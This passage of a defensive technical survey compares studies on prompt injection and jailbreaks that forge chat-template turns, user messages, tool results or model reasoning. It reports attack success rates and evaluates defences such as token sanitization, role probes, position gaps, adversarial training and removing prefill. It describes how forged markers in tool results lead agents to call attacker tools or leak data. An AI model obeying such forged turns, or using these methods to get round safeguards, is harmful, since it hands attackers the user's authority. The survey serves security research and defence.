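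| Attack | No treatment | Delete | Mask | Look-alikes | Yang and colleagues' encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction without markers | 62.5% | 62.2% | 62.2% | 62.3% | 62.4% |
| Forged user turn | 99.9% | 74.6% | 77.8% | 94.7% | 92.8% |
| Forged system turn | 46.9% | 64.5% | 61.8% | 59.7% | 68.0% |
| Forged tool result | 33.1% | 34.0% | 64.4% | 23.8% | 7.4% |

The encoder barely weakened the forged user turn. Deleting or masking the special tokens weakened it more, presumably because this also removed the text that looked like a turn boundary, which most models treated as one even when it was encoded as ordinary tokens.

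Every sanitization treatment made the forged system turn more successful on average. With the new encoder, the success rate rose from 25.7% to 90.9% on Llama 3.1, from 8.8% to 51.7% on Gemma 4 and from 0% to 27.0% on Ministral 3, but fell from 100% to 71.3% on Qwen 3.8. Yang and colleagues explain that the reserved identifiers put the instruction in a system message followed by a new, empty user message, and three of the models often ignored it there. Without the identifiers, the forged text stays inside the user's current message.

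The encoder did best against forged tool results, but nearly all of the improvement came from Qwen 3.8, where the attack success rate fell from 66.2% to 14.5%. On Ministral 3, masking raised the rate from 0% to 76.7%. A service should test its chosen treatment on its own model, because the success rate can rise on one model and fall on another, which the averages don't show.

### The same text with different identifiers

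Zhan and colleagues placed the forged markers in the output of a tool. Their main test used InjecAgent, a benchmark in which a tool result contains an instruction to call another tool, either to do something harmful or to steal the user's data. The attack succeeds if the model calls the attacker's tool next. They ran 400 cases for each type of attack.

Each case had versions with identical text. In one, the forged markers reached the model as reserved identifiers, and in another as ordinary tokens. Because splitting the markers makes the prompt 7 to 33 tokens longer, a third version kept the reserved identifiers but split some ordinary words until the lengths matched. The value of the reserved identifiers is the difference

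Δ = success rate with reserved identifiers at matched length − success rate with ordinary tokens

On Llama 3.1, the gap was 58.2 points for harmful actions and 50.2 for data theft. On Zhipu AI's GLM-4.5 it was 60.0 and 65.5, and on ByteDance's Seed-OSS it was 58.6 and 39.3. The extra tokens alone made almost no difference.

On Qwen3-8B, the gaps were only 8.1 and 0.5 points. The model generates written reasoning before it acts, which apparently let it detect the start of a new turn from the text. When Zhan and colleagues turned the reasoning off, the success rate with ordinary tokens for harmful actions fell from 75.3% to 35.8%, and the gap grew to 49.8 points.

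They also built a forged tool result using only markers that Hugging Face's option doesn't cover. The reserved identifiers added 9.4 to 19.9 points on the four models that have such markers, so the attacker keeps this advantage against a service that relies on the option. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of longer tasks where an attack succeeds only if it achieves the attacker's goal, the gap for the main attack was 10.3 points on Qwen3-8B and 6.8 on Qwen3-32B.

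All these figures describe an attacker who doesn't know about the defense. An attacker who adapted to it regained most of the lost success.

### Why the two results differ

Yang and colleagues' 7.1-point gap is the difference between the forged user turn's success rates with reserved identifiers (99.9%) and with ordinary tokens (92.8%). Ordinary tokens worked so often that reserved identifiers had little room to add more. The attack was also easy, because the model only had to print a string, and even an instruction without markers worked 62.4% of the time. Most of the gap came from Ministral 3, the one model with much room for improvement, where the difference was 32.8 points. With a differently worded instruction, the average gap was −1.2 points.

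In Zhan and colleagues' test, an attack succeeded if text in a tool result made the model call a tool that the user hadn't asked for. Attacks using ordinary tokens succeeded much less often in this test, except on Qwen3-8B.

The system message also affects the gap. In the test that found a 7.1-point gap, it only described the job. When Yang and colleagues added a warning that the user's message was data and that the model should ignore any instructions in it, the average gap across their five models grew to about 27 points. Both studies tested the 8B version of Llama 3.1, so its results are directly comparable.

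| Test on Llama 3.1 8B | Reserved identifiers | Ordinary tokens | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, job description only | 100.0% | 99.7% | 0.3 |
| Yang and colleagues, with the warning | 98.3% | 50.0% | 48.3 |
| Zhan and colleagues, harmful action | 97.8% | 39.7% | 58.2 |
| Zhan and colleagues, data theft | 99.2% | 49.1% | 50.2 |

In Zhan and colleagues' tests, an instruction without markers succeeded only 4.1% of the time when the model had the warning, but the forged turn with reserved identifiers succeeded almost as often as without it. Sanitization is therefore most useful when the model would resist the same instruction without markers, and does little for a model that follows any instruction it finds. On OpenAI's GPT-OSS, nearly all attacks succeeded with or without the warning, whatever the encoding.

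Neither study tested jailbreaks. The injected instructions asked for a harmless string or a tool call, not for anything that models are trained to refuse as unsafe. No one has measured how far sanitization would lower Virtual Context's success rate.

### Checking a deployed model

A team that runs its own model can check the token identifiers without attacking the model. This works only for reserved markers, not for markers written as ordinary text, like those of Vicuna and Llama 2.

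1. List all the model's reserved markers, including those for tool calls, tool results and reasoning. Don't rely on the "special" label.
2. Build a prompt with a harmless word in the user's message, using the same code as the live service. Replace the word with a marker and build the prompt again. If the second prompt contains more reserved identifiers than the first, the marker got through. With Qwen's tokenizer, for example, 151665 is the identifier that opens a tool result.
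3. Repeat this for every marker, and also place the markers in tool results and retrieved documents. Try them inside sentences and in other Unicode forms.
4. Convert the message's identifiers back into text and compare it with the original. Include leading spaces, accented letters and emoji. Zhan and colleagues found that one tempting shortcut, calling the tokenizer's inner splitting step directly, handles the markers correctly but loses some of these characters.
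5. Read the identifiers at the last point before they enter the model. If a later step turns the prompt back into text and tokenizes it again, the forged markers can become reserved identifiers after all.

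## Forged turns that survive filtering, and other defences

Even when a typed marker is split into ordinary tokens, a model can still mistake it for the start of a new turn, because models also infer the speaker from the style and layout of the text. In October 2026, Edelman and colleagues reported that imitation user messages inside tool results fooled five of six commercial models more than 95% of the time. Further training, stronger role signals and monitoring of the model's activations have all helped in experiments, though none of those experiments used Virtual Context. If a service lets callers write the start of the model's reply, an attacker doesn't need to forge a turn.

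### How a model works out who is speaking

A simple rule would identify the speaker every time: find the last reserved marker that opens a turn and read the role name after it, such as "user" or "tool". Edelman and colleagues prove that a transformer, the standard design for language models, needs only two layers to do this. In their construction, the second layer reads the role name at the position j with the highest score:

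κj + β(nⱼ + gⱼ + ηfⱼ)

Here nⱼ is 1 for the words "user" and "tool" and 0 for any other token. gⱼ is close to 1 if a genuine marker comes just before position j, and fⱼ is close to 1 if an imitation marker does. The constant κ favors later positions, and β sets the weight of the other terms. With η = 0, the model always identifies the true speaker. With η = 1, an imitation marker counts as much as a genuine one, so the model picks the most recent forged role.

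Ordinary conversations contain no imitation markers, so fⱼ is always 0 and η has no effect on the output. A model trained only on them therefore can't learn which value of η is right. The proof explains how a model can attribute every message correctly in training and still mistake a forged turn for a real one, though it doesn't establish that real models learn these particular weights.

Style is another cue to a text's role. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured its effect with role probes, simple classifiers that estimate from a model's activations which role the model assigns to each token. They trained the probes on identical web text placed between different role markers, so only the markers could distinguish the roles. They then placed tool markers around user messages from real conversations. On four open models, the probes still gave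 these messages an average probability of 76% to 88% of being user text.

Merely claiming a role also had an effect. Ye and colleagues hid a command in web pages telling an agent to leak a file, and varied the words around it, for example by stating that the text came from the user. Across 1,000 attempts, the agent obeyed 2% of the time in the group where the probe scored the command as least like a user's, and 70% of the time in the group where it scored the command as most like one.

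Ye and colleagues conclude that style overrides the markers, but Edelman and colleagues found more mixed results. They asked models whether a snippet of a conversation came from a tool, using either misleading style without forged markers or forged markers around random web text. Gemini 3.6 Flash was almost immune to misleading style but failed on forged markers, while GPT-5.4 did worse on misleading style. These results suggest why a forged turn that imitates both style and markers works so well, but they changed with the wording of the question, so they don't support a firm ranking of models.

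### Imitation users and imitation replies

For their main test, Edelman and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 write 24 tasks for an assistant with tools, in settings such as email and bank accounts. The user asked for one of these tasks, and a tool result contained a forged user message with another. On AgentDojo, where many of the attacker's tasks are obviously malicious, they also measured how often each model did the attacker's task when the user really asked for it. The last column divides the rate at which the model did the injected task by that control rate.

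| Model | Own test | AgentDojo, real user | AgentDojo, injected | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 49.8% | 47.8% | 96.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100% | 34.8% | 22.0% | 63.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 28.6% | 29.7% | 103.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98.8% | 65.5% | 43.2% | 65.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 98.5% | – | – | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | – | 66.6% | 61.7% | 92.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.5% | 46.9% | 45.2% | 96.3% |

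Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted some attacks in the first test but hardly any in the second. Opus 5's ratio exceeds 100% by less than the margin of error.

The permissive set-up let the attacker insert any characters into a tool result, whereas AgentDojo normally escapes characters such as quotes and line breaks, rewriting them so that they can't break the format. Escaping is worth doing, but it didn't reliably stop the attack. With AgentDojo's normal escaping, the attack still reached 86.6% of the control rate on GPT-5.4 but failed on Opus 5. When Edelman and colleagues changed the tool results to JSON and escaped quotes and line breaks, it reached 82.6% on GPT-5.4 and 83.6% on Opus 5.

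In all these tests, the forged markers reached the models as ordinary tokens, so re-encoding them would have changed nothing. This agrees with Yang and colleagues, whose forged user turn still succeeded 92.8% of the time when encoded as ordinary tokens. It is harder to reconcile with the gap of 39 to 66 points that Zhan and colleagues found on three model families. Edelman and colleagues think the attack works without reserved identifiers if implemented correctly.

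All of this is prompt injection, in which the attacker controls a web page or an email and impersonates the user to gain the user's authority. In Virtual Context, the attacker is the user and forges the model's reply to get something the model would refuse to give any user. The AgentDojo figures therefore don't measure how often jailbreaks succeed.

Ye and colleagues tested a more closely related attack. They took harmful requests and added made-up reasoning in the style that the target model uses when it thinks before answering. Six OpenAI models complied with at most 4% of the plain requests, but with 60% on average when the forged reasoning was added. Absurd justifications, such as the color of the user's shirt, worked almost as often as plausible ones (60% versus 63%). But when another model reworded the reasoning and kept its argument, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. A filter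 for special tokens doesn't change the style of the text, so it can't be expected to stop this attack. It is less clear whether a forged "Sure, here is" gains as much from style, since it has only a few words in which to imitate the model.

### Training against forged turns

Developers can train a model on forgeries, but Edelman and colleagues found that the benefit barely carried over from one kind of forgery to another. They trained one version of Qwen3.5-27B on misleading style and another on forged markers, then tested both on forgeries that neither had been trained on. The table shows how often each version identified the right speaker.

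| Test | Original model | Trained on style | Trained on markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No forgery | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Misleading style | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Forged markers, Qwen's format | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Forged markers, other formats | 0% | 36.2% | 100% |

Edelman and colleagues also trained a tiny model from scratch, and teaching it to resist misleading style created a new weakness. The model had relied on style and ignored forged markers, but after this training it relied on markers and couldn't tell forged ones from genuine ones. The team reports no version of Qwen trained on both misleading style and forged markers, which is the obvious next thing to try.

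Training can also teach a model to recognize an attack without teaching it anything about roles. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Role Separation*, trained GPT-3.5 to rank the operator's instructions above the user's, then tested it with an added sentence telling it to ignore its restrictions. The trained model refused 99.8% of requests when the sentence was in the user's message and 99.2% when it was in the operator's instructions, where it should have carried more weight. The original model refused 100% and 74% respectively, so the training made it less sensitive to the source of the sentence.

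The closest thing to a tested defense against Virtual Context is the adversarial training in *ChatBug*. Jiang and colleagues trained Vicuna on examples of their own attacks, including the overflow attack, which puts an affirmative opening after the genuine separator. When that opening was "Sure, here is", the training reduced the share of replies that a classifier judged harmful from 89.4% to 1.9%. It also lowered the model's score on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of conversation and instruction following, from 6.28 to 6.02. Jiang and colleagues consider this a significant loss, equivalent to dropping from about the level of the largest Llama 2 chat model to below the smallest.

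A system prompt reminding Vicuna to be responsible left the attack's success rate at 63.3% and lowered the model's MT-Bench score to 6.07. A method that changes how the model picks its tokens left the success rate at 90.0% and lowered the score to 5.93.

However, Jiang and colleagues trained the model on 60% of their attack examples and tested it on the other 40%, so the test used the same types of attack as the training. Given the Qwen results, the protection may not extend to a forgery built differently, such as one with a second separator after the opening.

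### Marking roles outside the text

An alternative is to give the model a signal that no one can type. The software assigns each token a position number, and Wang and colleagues left a gap in these numbers between the operator's instructions and the user's message. If the last token of the instructions has position k, the first token of the user's message has position k + 1 + d instead of k + 1, where d is 256 or 512. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B with this gap in place.

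The system prompt told the model to check a password, and the attacks tried to extract the prompt or gain access. The gap helped most against one set of extraction attempts. Gemma resisted 92% of them with the gap and 70% after the same fine-tuning without it, while Llama resisted 62% and 33%. The improvement against attempts to gain access was smaller, from 37% to 50% for Gemma and from 33% to 37% for Llama. On another attack set, Llama did slightly worse with the gap. Fine-tuning the markers to be more distinctive improved resistance by at most 5 percentage points on any attack. On ordinary input, the gap slightly lowered Llama's accuracy at checking passwords, from 98% to between 96% and 97%.

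A gap could in principle help against Virtual Context too. If the service left one before the model's reply, a forged reply would be on the user's side of it. But Wang and colleagues only put a gap between the operator's text and the user's, and Edelman and colleagues point out that work on such signals has not tested forged markers. The method also requires retraining the model, which most customers of a closed model cannot do.

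### Comparing the perceived role with the true one

The service always has the true source of each message, so it can check whether part of a tool result looks to the model like the user's words and flag it before the model acts. Ye and colleagues had left open whether role probes could do this, and Edelman and colleagues built a version that does. They trained the probe on correctly templated conversations filled with random tokens, so the training data contained no real attacks or coherent sentences. The probe scores each token, and the most suspicious token determines the score of the whole tool result, so an attacker can't hide a forgery by padding it with harmless text.

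On Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 31B, the probe could detect over 99% of the forgeries that had fooled the model at least once in eight attempts, with no false alarms in 2,156 clean runs. With a sample of that size, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about one in 700, and live traffic may be more varied than the test data.

Asking the model who had sent a passage worked as well as the probe at first. But when the tool result also contained an instruction to attribute everything to the tool, this method's detection rate fell to 25% on Qwen and 0% on Gemma. The probe still caught every case. However, that instruction targeted the question, and Edelman and colleagues report no attack optimized against the probe.

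Other role probes have done much less well. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) adapted Ye and colleagues' method to user messages and compared attacks with harmless text in matching templates. The probes scored between 0.63 and 0.82, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The test was exploratory and measured how much the text resembled a system message, so it doesn't contradict the better result, but it does show that role probes vary in accuracy.

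Edelman and colleagues' probe can't detect an injected instruction that doesn't imitate anyone. It also wouldn't catch Virtual Context, because it only separates tool output from everything else and puts user and assistant text in the same class. A suitable version would look for assistant-like text in the user's message. It would detect the forged text itself, whereas the input filters that flagged Virtual Context prompts probably did so because of their harmful requests. It would also have to avoid flagging messages from users who paste in an earlier chat.

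### Prefill needs no forgery

Prefill openly lets the caller supply the first words of the reply, and the model continues from there. Virtual Context attempts the same thing with a forged separator, whereas prefilled words come after the genuine separator and no second one follows. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* recommended prefill for harmless purposes, such as skipping preambles or getting output in JSON.

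*Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026) tested 23 types of prefilled opening on 50 open-weight models, using 179 clearly harmful requests. A reply counted as a success only if two separate judge models rated it as harmful enough. With five versions of each type of opening, the best type succeeded on 74% of requests for GLM-4.7 and over 90% for several other recent large models. When a request counted as a success if any of the 115 openings worked, the success rate approached 100% for nearly every model and reached 75% for the most resistant, Qwen3-Next Thinking.

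Repeating a request also helps an attacker who doesn't use prefill. When Struppek and colleagues made each request 115 times this way, DeepSeek-R1 gave a harmful reply to 83% of the requests. The researchers also counted cases where a model wrote harmful material in its reasoning and then refused in its final answer.

Success depended heavily on the wording of the opening. A generic "Sure, I can help you with that" succeeded on only 19.6% of requests, averaged over six recent models. Naming the request raised this to 47.1%, and more elaborate openings reached as much as 73.7%. Zhou and colleagues' opening, "Sure, here is" followed by the request, belongs to the middle group. Even with five tries, a real prefill of that type worked less than half the time. A forged one would probably do worse on a similar model, since the model must first treat it as its own output.

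Anthropic has removed prefill from newer models. Claude Opus 4.6, released on February 5, doesn't support it, according to the *Claude Platform release notes* (2026). Prefilled requests to Claude Fable 5.1 return an error, as they did with Fable 5, according to the model's *migration guide*. The same restriction applies to the next versions, according to the *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*. Anthropic suggests using the system prompt instead and doesn't present the change as a safety measure, but it closes a route that had worked for attackers. In 2024, Jiang and colleagues' overflow attack got harmful replies from Claude 3 Opus for up to 48.1% of requests, compared with none for plain requests.

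Removing prefill doesn't affect markers typed into a user's message, so a service also has to sanitize tokens to close both routes. Sanitization alone doesn't affect prefill, because the caller uses a separate field and types no marker. This also applies to companies that host open models, since several providers' interfaces accept prefill.

Neither measure stops people who run a model themselves, because they control the tokenizer, the template and the first words of the reply, and can switch off any outside filter. The only defence left is the model's own training, and they can undo that too. Struppek and colleagues tested versions of three models after others had removed the safeguards from their weights. Without any prefill, these models gave harmful replies to between 78.2% and 98.3% of the requests.
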